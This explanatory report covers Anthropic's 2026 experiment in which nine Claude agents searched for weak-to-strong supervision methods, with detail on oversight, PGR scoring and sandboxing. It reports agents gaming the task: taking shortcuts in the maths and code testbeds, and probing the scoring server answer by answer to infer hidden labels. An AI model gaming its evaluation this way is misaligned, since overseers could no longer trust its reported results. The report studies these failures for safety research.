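# Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with nine Claude agents as automated alignment researchers

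## Background: supervising a model stronger than its supervisor

On 14 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that nine copies of its language model Claude Opus 4.6 had done research in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu, Joe Benton, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike ran the experiment, partly within the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds and mentors AI safety researchers, and describe it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The nine copies looked for ways to train a strong model when the only answers it can learn from are those of a weaker one. On a scale where 0 is the weaker model's performance and 1 is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, the copies reached 0.97 within five days. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven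 days of work with methods from earlier papers.

### How people train and test a model

A language model starts out as a *base model*, which its developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A base model has broad knowledge and can readily continue any document, but it does not reliably follow instructions. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a far smaller set of examples to fit the model to a particular use. Many of these examples carry a *label*, which is the answer the model should learn to give, such as that a proof is valid or that the second of two replies is better.

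Chat assistants learn much of their behaviour from labels that record people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a separate *reward model* to predict which reply people will prefer. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers test it on examples it has not seen. They divide their labelled data into a *training split* and a *test split*, train on the first and count correct answers on the second. An *in-distribution* test uses examples from the same sources as the training data. An *out-of-distribution* test uses examples from different sources and is usually harder. For example, if the better reply is longer in most of the training conversations, a model may learn to prefer longer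 replies. That preference will raise its score on an in-distribution test, but a test on conversations from other sources may reveal it.

### Scalable oversight

These procedures depend on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A person could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly. Labels from such a person would contain mistakes, and fine-tuning on them might teach the model to produce work that only looks right.

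This difficulty is called *scalable oversight*, a term whose meaning has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used it for the problem of training a system well when people can check only a small part of what it does. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task needs. A supervisor who lacks time can still check a sample of the work properly, but one who lacks the skill cannot be sure of any single check.

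In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that the field was still working "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what models produced. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collect reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of this output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also know of no documented case in which a leading developer uses a scalable oversight protocol in production. Anthropic's experiment concerns supervisors who lack the skill to judge a model's work, a problem that is much harder to observe today.

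Oversight techniques are hard to study on a model that is no more capable than the researchers because, as Bowman and colleagues point out, the techniques are then often unnecessary and cumbersome. They addressed this with *sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only judge the results at the end. For instance, researchers could test whether people with no medical training can get only sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed a great deal of both research and misinformation.

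In their trial, participants consulted an unreliable chat assistant while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story with a five-minute limit. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with five participants and 100 questions for each task. On each task, one participant outscored the model without help (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the other four). The researchers excluded that person's results because the design requires participants who know less than the model. Such an experiment needs human participants, and it works only while the model's ability lies between those of two human groups.

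### A small model in the human's place

Burns and colleagues replaced the human participants with a small language model that acts as the supervisor, a set-up Anthropic calls *weak-to-strong supervision*. They fine-tune the small model on *ground-truth labels*, the correct answers in a dataset, which makes it a competent but fallible teacher. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tune a much larger base model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tune a copy of the large model on ground-truth labels to find the *ceiling*, the performance it can reach with good supervision. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes. Because the researchers already have the correct answers, they can compute PGR as soon as training ends, for any pair of models.

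A student trained to reproduce its teacher's labels might not outperform the teacher, because a student that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce the errors. Burns and colleagues hoped that the student could do better by using what it already knew as a base model. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal grasp of whether code works, so the teacher does not have to teach it that skill. The labels only have to indicate which of the model's abilities the task requires, and labels that are mostly right may be enough.

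The results varied considerably by task. On 22 standard language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's, raised recovery to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, students usually recovered about 10%. This last result matters most for alignment practice because reward models predict preferences. OpenAI acknowledged in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), its announcement of the paper, that the confidence method did not work on preference data. Anthropic's agents later worked on public data of this kind.

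Burns and colleagues acknowledged that using a small model in place of a human supervisor may make the problem look easier than it is. A future model that has learned from human writing will be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, and it could simply give that answer even when it is wrong. Small models' mistakes seem harder to copy: in the experiments, larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller students did. To test what happens when copying is easy, the team added to every question a sentence revealing the teacher's answer. Average recovery fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. A high score is therefore weak evidence about human supervision unless human errors are also hard to copy.

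The results may also be inflated because the tasks were familiar to the models. Base models were trained on text by people who could do these tasks, whereas no text records superhuman judgement. However, weak labels can also bring out knowledge that a model acquired without ever seeing the task done. The team had AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, label pictures for a stronger vision model that had been pretrained without labels. The stronger model reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%.

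Later work has looked for ways to keep the student from absorbing the teacher's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small predictor to estimate from the teacher's internal activations which of its labels are correct, then trains the student only on the labels that pass. The amount of data also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually destroyed the student's advantage. Burns and colleagues had expected this in theory, because a student that simply fits the teacher's labels becomes a perfect copy of the teacher when given unlimited data.

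### Why Anthropic wanted to automate the research

Leike and Kirchner co-wrote the OpenAI paper, but the goal of automating alignment research slightly predates it. In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* announced an OpenAI team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI planned to run this system on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align AI far beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues adopted the plan and saw weak-to-strong methods as a way to align the automated researcher, which they expected to surpass people in some important respects. By 2026 Leike and Kirchner were at Anthropic, and the order of work had reversed, with automated researchers now looking for weak-to-strong methods.

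Wen and colleagues explain why they want such help: "We have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." When people spend time improving methods for well-specified problems, they have less time for vaguer, riskier projects that depend more on human judgement. Agents could take over the well-specified work, and adding agents is easier and cheaper than hiring. They suggest that, in principle, thousands of agents working in parallel could do months of human research in hours.

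This is the company's own account of its needs, and the figures behind it are rough. Leike cites an informal poll from around November 2025 in which managers of alignment teams were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The managers therefore placed a real but limited value on the help then available. Leike also judged that only a very small part of the time spent on alignment research went to decisions requiring research taste, an intuitive sense of which ideas will work. If so, a model without taste could still take over most of the work. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, still described researchers' time as the bottleneck.

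Weak-to-strong supervision suited the purpose because a computer can calculate the score, so an agent can try an idea, read the result and try another. Anthropic says it also chose the problem because most alignment research has no such score. If agents found much better weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, the company could use those methods to train agents to judge work that people find hard to grade, such as the planning of a research project.

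A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An *agent* is a language model inside a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as editing a file or starting a training run, and returns the results to it as text. This cycle can repeat for hours without a person stepping in. Anthropic calls a Claude agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments by itself an *automated alignment researcher*, or AAR.

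Delegating research to AI agents under supervision saves time only if checking an agent's idea takes less work than coming up with it. Wen and colleagues say that checking took far less work for their nine agents. But the amount to check is rising, because Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, as it states in *When AI builds itself*. Bodkin and colleagues cite the company's own measurements, which show that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. On Anthropic's scale, Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the person can do all of that without understanding what Claude has made.

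## The task: training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The agents' main task was to train a model that can tell which of two chat replies is better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, gives an example. A user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. In reply A, the assistant claims to have attached a finished one. In reply B, it explains that a sudoku has 81 squares in a 9 × 9 grid and starts describing how to fill them in. The model reads the request, both replies and the claim that A is more helpful and harmless than B, then answers whether the claim is true or false.

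For each comparison, the weak teacher's label is a probability that reply A is better. In the version Burns and colleagues used, the teacher scores each reply, and the difference between the scores determines the probability. A label of 0.7 for the sudoku pair would mean that the teacher leans towards A without being sure. The teacher could easily be wrong, for instance because A sounds more like a completed job.

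The teacher has to label comparisons it did not train on. Otherwise it could repeat memorised answers, and its labels would be more accurate than its judgement of new comparisons. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues kept language-benchmark examples that shared a question on the same side of the split.

The researchers then fine-tune the student on all the teacher's labels. A single wrong label does little harm, but if the teacher makes a consistent mistake, such as usually favouring replies that sound finished, the student can learn it. The research group EleutherAI describes the outcome as a balance between evidence and prior expectation. The labels are better evidence for the teacher's rules of thumb than for the correct answers, but pretraining may have made the correct answers the more natural pattern for the student to learn. Finally, the student judges new comparisons on its own,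 and its accuracy against the ground-truth labels determines the score.

### The two models

The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, is a chat assistant with about half a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, is a base model with about four billion. Both belong to the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download them.

Wen and colleagues give three reasons for choosing these two models. They differ substantially in performance, so there is a gap to recover. The teacher does better than chance on all the tasks, so its labels contain some information. Both are small enough that each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours, so an agent can test many ideas in a few days.

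EleutherAI had earlier paired a teacher of the same size and family as Anthropic's with a student twice as large, Llama 3 8B. The student consistently outperformed its teacher on 21 standard language datasets. EleutherAI tried changing the training objective, dropping suspicious labels and retraining the student on its own answers, but none of these consistently widened the margin. It concluded that plain training on the teacher's labels may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about those tasks. Anthropic's tasks left more room for improvement, since most existing methods recovered only about 0.2 of the gap.

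### The three testbeds

Anthropic's team built three sets of yes-or-no questions, which it calls testbeds. Each has separate training splits for the teacher and the student, plus an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution test split.

The chat testbed takes its training data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections from the chipmaker NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons of replies from 17 language models. Three to five people independently judged each pair, on a scale from one reply being much better to the other being much better. The researchers averaged the three judgements that agreed most closely. They discarded any pair on which those three differed widely, and any pair for which someone found neither reply valid. "Ground truth" on this testbed therefore means the shared opinion of a few people,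 on pairs where they largely agreed.

The out-of-distribution chat test uses other datasets, in which "better" means something somewhat different. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers six areas, including factual accuracy, safety and precise instructions. Most areas compare one correct reply with three faulty ones, and the way correctness is established varies by area. For an instruction such as answering without the letter u, a program checks whether the reply complies. For factual accuracy, two language models have to agree. *RM-Bench* (2024) focuses on subtle differences in content and distracting differences in style. When style interfered, even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat random guessing. A student that has learned only to match the preferences of HelpSteer's annotators, or to favor polished prose, should do badly on the out-of-distribution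 test.

In the maths and code testbeds, the model reads a problem and a proposed solution, and decides whether the solution is correct.

| Testbed | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Maths verification | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a public training set | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US school competition |
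| Code verification | Easy to medium problems from TACO, a set of programming exercises | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Wen and colleagues tried to make all three testbeds resistant to cheating. They made sure a model could not solve them simply by remembering its pretraining data. In the code testbed, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not predict whether a solution was correct.

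Despite these precautions, the agents found shortcuts in maths and code that bypassed both models. The researchers therefore used only the chat testbed for *hill-climbing*, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping what raises the score. They reserved maths and code for testing finished methods. The chat data was probably harder to exploit in this way because an agent can run a program to see whether it works, but has no comparable test for whether one chat reply is more helpful than another.

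### What the agents could see

The agents could read the questions and the teacher's labels for the student's training split. The researchers removed all ground-truth labels, for both training and test data, from the isolated environments where the agents worked and kept them on a separate server. An agent could send its predictions for the test questions to this server any number of times and receive a PGR score each time.

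Each score depends on the hidden answers, so it also reveals a little about them. Burns and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. They checked their methods against ground truth many times during development, but they held back their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. Anthropic's maths and code testbeds serve a similar purpose.

Anyone who repeats the experiment has to keep the agents from accessing the correct labels. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of Anthropic's released code, warns that agents running directly on a researcher's machine may be able to access them. The code has isolated modes that prevent this.

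### What counts as a legitimate solution

A legitimate method uses the weak teacher's labels or the strong student's existing capabilities. Wen and colleagues say they set maths and code aside because the agents succeeded there "without leveraging weak supervision or strong model latent capabilities at all".

Under this rule, a method may ignore the teacher completely. The algorithm that Wen, Ankner and colleagues developed, Internal Coherence Maximization, is an example. It looks for a set of labels *D* that makes sense to the strong model as a whole, and it rates each candidate set by

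U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum, over all examples, of the log-probability the model assigns to the label when it sees the remaining labelled examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. Without I(D), the algorithm could score well by giving every example the same label, which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

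The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises U and some that lower U, which helps it escape from poor early choices. It accepts changes that lower U less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels. On tests of truthfulness and school maths, this worked as well as fine-tuning on ground-truth labels. On chat comparisons, it worked better than fine-tuning on labels from crowdworkers.

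Such a method could achieve a high PGR without any supervision from the teacher. Anthropic's study allows it, and a simpler method of this kind was among the four earlier methods that the human researchers tuned. Allowing it fits the purpose of the research because, if people cannot judge a model's work reliably, a technique that doesn't need their judgement is useful, as long as it finds the quality they care about.

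That condition can fail. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and their algorithm did no better than chance. The model had no reason to connect quality with the sun, and the unlabelled poems did not reveal the preference. A teacher that had learned it, even imperfectly, would have supplied the missing information.

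Some other methods that ignore the teacher break the rule. One agent found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and had the student always choose it. That works because of how the researchers assembled the data, so its success isn't evidence of what the student knows. Running code to see whether it works is a less obvious violation, because programmers normally do this. It breaks the rule because the tests came from Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more capable than the student. For the same reason, an agent may not label the chat replies itself. The student would then be learning from a stronger model, and the experiment would no longer be about weak supervision.

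The boundary is slightly blurred, because training can add to what the student knows without using hidden labels. Burns and colleagues improved recovery on ChatGPT comparisons by about 10–20% when they first trained the student to reproduce all the replies, good and bad, without showing it which ones people preferred. They acknowledged that some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have received a little good supervision this way.

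### A wider range of methods than in 2023

Burns and colleagues focused mainly on generalisation, where the student outperforms the flawed labels it learned from. Besides the confidence term, their main ideas were the extra training on replies and a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next. The chain helped with chess but not with chat preferences. They also briefly tried many standard techniques, such as adding random noise to the labels or training only on the teacher's most confident labels, but most brought little or no improvement. Burns and colleagues regarded improving the supervisor's own judgements as a complementary line of research.

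Anthropic's study allows both kinds of technique, as well as methods that use no teacher. For example, an agent may train the student to write critiques that help the teacher produce better labels. This freedom suits the practical goal of making the student perform well, but it changes what a high score means. A high PGR in the 2023 study showed that a student had generalised well from weak labels, whereas in Anthropic's it may mainly show that the agents found a good way to use the student's existing knowledge.

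Burns and colleagues were also wary of methods that rely on *prompting*, which means asking a model a question without training it further. They suspected that prompting works unusually well on tasks that resemble the model's pretraining text, and so might work better in their experiments than on superhuman tasks. Anthropic's agents were free to use the student's answers to such prompts.

### The analogy with human oversight

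The experiment is useful for alignment if the teacher can stand in for people and the student for a future AI system more capable than people. This comparison depends on several assumptions, some much more likely to be true than others.

The teacher must be less capable than the student, as people would be when supervising future models. The researchers could measure capability directly, so they chose a pair of models that met this condition. They also chose a teacher whose labels were better than chance, but people's labels may not always be. Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right on only 53.8% of the examples meant for training, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model trained on good labels reached about 80% on the same task. When human labels are that poor, methods that depend on a moderately reliable teacher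 may get little useful information from them.

Another premise is that a method that works when researchers have the correct answers will also work when nobody has them. The agents could find out from a server which of their ideas worked, but people overseeing a superhuman system would have no such server. EleutherAI found that the value of a technique varied greatly between datasets, and argued that supervisors would need a check more reliable than ordinary human judgement to confirm that a model had generalised as intended. Anthropic's procedure could therefore find a good method for future use, but could not confirm that the method had worked on a superhuman system.

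The approach also depends on the student not hiding what it knows. Burns and colleagues assume that a base model, however intelligent, has no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive its supervisors. That assumption is reasonable for Qwen3-4B-Base, but an experiment with such a small model provides almost no evidence about whether it will hold for much more capable ones.

Finally, the student's judgement has to be useful for aligning other systems. Developers would probably use the student as a reward model, and an assistant in training might then find replies that the student mistakenly rates highly. Burns and colleagues did not test their students for this problem, and PGR measures only accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

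### Disanalogies the two Qwen models share

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. One is that a small model's mistakes may be harder for the strong model to copy than a person's. Anthropic's experiment has the same weakness, because Qwen3-4B-Base was trained to predict mostly human writing, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be good at predicting the errors of a half-billion-parameter model.

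The type of error can matter as much as the number. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes. Students often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random, but when the mistakes were on the longest questions, students learned the pattern quickly and performed worse. Human errors may well follow patterns that a language model can learn easily. As one check, the 2023 paper proposes having schoolchildren supervise today's strongest models and comparing the results.

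Anthropic's student may copy more of its teacher's errors than the students in the 2023 experiments did, which would make the task slightly more realistic in that respect. Larger students copied fewer errors in those experiments, and Anthropic's student has only eight times as many parameters as its teacher.

The other main difference, that the students are already familiar with the tasks from pretraining, applies fully to Anthropic's pair. The researchers' precautions against memorisation keep the student from recalling particular answers. But human writing is full of helpful advice, worked maths solutions and discussions of faulty code, so the student has a general sense of what good work looks like.

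The testbeds also have limitations. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that standard datasets unduly favor methods that rely on a model's own knowledge. Correctness is usually the most prominent feature of the data, the training examples contain equal numbers of each answer, and every question has a definite answer. The team built datasets without these features and found that none of the techniques they tested was reliable, including one that an agent later used in a high-scoring method. For example, when the team tried to classify public statements by factual accuracy, most techniques sorted them by political leaning instead.

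Anthropic's data has at least two of these conveniences. The code testbed contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions at each level of difficulty. That balance removes a shortcut, but in a real search for malicious code, almost every example is harmless. HelpSteer's filtering removes many of the questions on which people disagree. Anthropic's chat test is more demanding in one respect, because RM-Bench deliberately sets style against substance, which makes correctness less prominent. Canavan and colleagues did not test training on a weak teacher's labels, so their results apply most directly to methods that rely on the student alone.

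## The score: performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered (PGR) combines three accuracies into one number:

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher accuracy).

SourcePulse gives the same formula for Anthropic's released code. Each accuracy is the share of test questions a model answers correctly. The student's accuracy comes from the predictions an agent submits, so it is the only one of the three that the agent can change.

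Wen and colleagues report their results as PGR and do not state the accuracies behind them, so the accuracies in this example are invented. Suppose the test has 2,000 questions, the teacher answers 60% of them correctly, and the ceiling is 80%. The gap is then 20 percentage points, or 400 questions.

| Model (invented figures) | Correct answers out of 2,000 | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 1,200 | 60% | 0 |
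| Student trained with a mediocre method | 1,292 | 64.6% | 0.23 |
| Student trained with an excellent method | 1,588 | 79.4% | 0.97 |
| Ceiling | 1,600 | 80% | 1 |

The better student falls only 12 questions short of the ceiling, but it still gets 412 questions wrong.

Anthropic's main chat score comes from a test that mixes in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions. If the researchers pool the questions before applying the formula, whichever part has the larger gap counts for more. Suppose half the questions have a gap of 5 points and the other half a gap of 35. A method that closed the 35-point gap completely but brought no improvement on the other half of the test would score 0.875.

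### Scores below 0 and above 1

A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative PGR. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer3, one of the collections in Anthropic's chat testbed. The teacher, a Llama model with one billion parameters, reached 74.03%, and the ceiling for an eight-billion-parameter student was 79.34%. The student, trained with the confidence term from the 2023 OpenAI paper, reached only 71.91%, a PGR of −0.40.

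A score above 1 means that the student outperformed the ceiling model. This can happen because the ceiling is just the result of another training run. When the teacher and ceiling are close, the formula can turn a small lead into a huge score. Le and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on an older public collection of helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic. The teacher reached 71.05% and the ceiling 71.31%, a gap of about six questions in a test of 2,332. One student reached 72.77%, for a PGR of 6.6, and another reached 67.63%, for a PGR of about −13.

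The formula doesn't work if the teacher outperforms the ceiling model, because the denominator is then negative and better students get lower scores. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and lists accuracy beside it throughout. The teacher can easily outperform the ceiling model on out-of-distribution tests, because training on correct labels from one source may not help much on another. When Le and colleagues trained their Qwen models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on the older Anthropic collection, the teacher reached 59.43% and the ceiling model only 58.40%. The formula would give a student with 67.63% accuracy a score of about −8, and one with 56.82% a score of about 2.5. For out-of-distribution tests, Le and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the difference in accuracy between student and teacher.

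Anthropic's pair should be much less prone to these extremes because its gap is substantial.

### How a small gap magnifies noise

Even with a healthy gap, PGR is less precise than two decimal places suggest. A test contains only some of the questions that the researchers could have asked, and a different selection would have given a slightly different accuracy. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is

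√(p(1 − p) / n).

For the invented student with 79.4% accuracy on 2,000 questions, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, or about 0.05 of PGR when divided by the 20-point gap. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so the interval around a measured score of 0.97 would run from about 0.88 to 1.06. If the gap were only 5 points, the same standard error would be 0.18 of PGR.

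This calculation treats the other two accuracies as exact, but they come from the same limited test. Measuring the ceiling one point too high lowers PGR by approximately PGR/gap, with the gap in points. Measuring the teacher one point too high lowers it by approximately (1 − PGR)/gap. For a score near 1, an error in the ceiling therefore matters almost as much as an error in the student's accuracy, while an error in the teacher's has little effect. Some of the error cancels out because all three models answer the same questions, so an unusually easy test raises all three accuracies.

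A direct comparison of two models on the same questions takes account of this. Suppose the student with a score of 0.97 and the ceiling model give different answers to 200 of the 2,000 questions. The standard error of the difference between their totals is then about √200, or 14 questions. They are only 12 questions apart, so the test could not show that the ceiling model was better. The gap between the scores of 0.23 and 0.97 is 296 questions, which is far too large to be explained by the chance selection of questions.

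Training also adds noise, because developers start each run from a *random seed*, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples, and different seeds produce slightly different models. Le and colleagues trained each model with three seeds. For the Llama student that learned from HelpSteer3 by plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.72 points, which is 0.14 of PGR when the gap is 5.31 points. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a similar uncertainty in accuracy, 77.5% ± 0.9 points, for a pair of models with a gap of about 21 points. The PGR there is 0.421 ± 0.042, more than three times as precise because the gap is larger.

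Wen and colleagues show standard errors for the methods that the human researchers tuned, but not for the agents' 0.97. The agents could submit predictions without limit, so 0.97 is also the highest of a great many scores, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be somewhat too high.

### The ceiling is not an upper limit

In practice, the ceiling is the accuracy that one training procedure happened to achieve, though Burns and colleagues describe it as "everything the strong model knows" about a task. If the researchers in the invented example had trained the ceiling model to 81%, the student with 79.4% would score 0.92 instead of 0.97. With a ceiling of 79%, the same student would score 1.02.

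This matters most when a new method includes something that would help any model, whatever labels it learned from. In the 2023 study, for example, extra training on chat replies also improved models that learned from ground-truth labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same training. PGR still rose, but the improvement would have looked larger than it was if they had kept the old ceiling.

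Anthropic's agents were free to add such steps. For example, an agent could train several copies of the student and average their predictions. This often improves accuracy, and it would probably also help models trained on ground-truth labels. A server that receives only predictions cannot raise the ceiling to match, so some of a high PGR could come from better training in general rather than better use of weak labels. That would still be useful to a developer, but it would be weaker evidence about supervision.

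The teacher may also have knowledge that the ceiling model lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the teachers scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, for a PGR of about 0.46. But the ceiling models got some questions wrong that the teachers got right, and the students answered 42.2% of those correctly. A student that combined all the knowledge of its teacher and its ceiling model would have scored 89.2%. With that higher ceiling, the students' PGR was only 0.33.

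A PGR of 1 is therefore a sensible target, but a method that reaches it may not have achieved the best performance possible with the two models.

### Recovery, accuracy and success

A higher PGR does not always mean a more accurate model. In the experiment with AlexNet as the teacher, Burns and colleagues also trained a second, weaker student. It reached 60.7% accuracy, against the stronger student's 64.2%, but its PGR was higher (0.578 compared with 0.415) because its ceiling was only 63.7%. PGR measures how much of a model's potential the weak labels brought out, and the stronger student fell much further short of its ceiling.

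For this reason, comparing scores across different pairs of models can be misleading. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found differences in PGR between weak teachers uninformative and relies on test accuracy instead. Studies also differ in what they put into the formula. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC instead of accuracy. For a yes-or-no task, this is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. EleutherAI also left out four datasets on which the teacher, student and ceiling model were all nearly perfect, because there was almost no gap to recover. These problems mostly don't arise within Anthropic's chat testbed, where every method starts from the same two models and is tested on the same questions, so a higher score means higher accuracy.

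The 0.97 PGR in Anthropic's experiment is the score of the best method the agents found. The headline of NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Claude Achieves 97% Success Rate in Automated AI Alignment Research* presents it as a success rate, although the article correctly gives the figure as performance gap recovery. A 97% success rate would mean that 97 out of every 100 attempts worked, but the 0.97 doesn't measure how many of the agents' other ideas failed.

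The 97% score measures how much of the performance gap between two small models the agents recovered on one set of chat comparisons, not how much of the alignment problem they solved. Even a student that closed the gap completely would judge many comparisons wrongly. Anthropic cautions that the result does not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

### The scoring server

When an agent submits its student's answers to the test questions, the server compares them with the hidden labels and returns the PGR. According to SourcePulse, the released code also includes a web dashboard where researchers can start and monitor experiments and compare methods on a leaderboard.

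The server gives the agent a single number and no list of its mistakes. Without the server, the agent would have to rely on indirect signs of progress, such as whether the student gives consistent answers when the order of the two replies is reversed.

An agent can still work out individual labels from a single score if the score is precise enough. In the invented example, the gap is 400 questions, so each extra correct answer raises PGR by 1/400, or 0.0025. An agent can change one answer, resubmit its predictions, and tell whether the new answer is correct by whether the score rises or falls. Some of Anthropic's agents did this. Rounding the score to the nearest 0.05 would make this much harder, but it would also hide small, genuine improvements from an agent trying to build on them.

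Keeping the labels on a server also doesn't show how an agent arrived at its predictions. A student that has learned to recognise helpful replies gets the same PGR as a shortcut that produces the same answers, so someone has to examine the method to tell them apart.

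## How the nine agents were equipped and coordinated

Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it a *scaffold*, which consists of tools, instructions and a workflow. All nine agents had the same scaffold and used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Wen and colleagues did not retrain the model, and they kept the scaffold sparse. It gave each agent a workspace, starter code and ways to exchange results with the others, but no procedure for doing research.

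### One agent and its tools

Each agent worked in its own *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where it could write files and run programs without interfering with the other agents. Edge's *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research*, a summary of the released code, describes two ways to set up the sandbox. On a researcher's own machine, the agent runs in a closed container with access only to the data folder and some stored results, which it can read but not change. To run many agents at once, a central server starts them on rented cloud processors and retries after failures.

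The agents had helper functions for training a model and for *inference* (getting answers from a trained model), the two operations they needed most often. The released code trains with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory and time by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small number of additional ones. It also stores the teacher's predictions in advance, so an agent doesn't need to run the teacher again for every experiment. An agent only had to write the new part of each method it tried.

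The agents also received working code for the methods that the human researchers had tuned, so they did not have to reconstruct this earlier work from published papers. One method trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. A third relies on the student's own answers before any training, and a fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Anthropic's graph of the agents' progress starts at the human researchers' score of 0.23.

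Three groups of tools connected an agent to the world outside its sandbox:

- tools for submitting predictions to the scoring server and receiving a PGR
- tools for posting findings to a shared forum and reading other agents' posts
- tools for uploading code to shared storage and downloading other agents' code

Each agent also received some background on training and running models and, in the main experiment, a short suggestion about where to start.

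### From a hypothesis to a forum post

Suppose an agent's starting suggestion is to reweight the training data, so that some examples influence the student more than others. The agent guesses that an example should count for more when the teacher's label matches the one the student would have given before training. This will work only if the untrained student labels consistently. The agent can check that in a few minutes by showing the student 300 pairs of replies, then the same pairs in reverse order.

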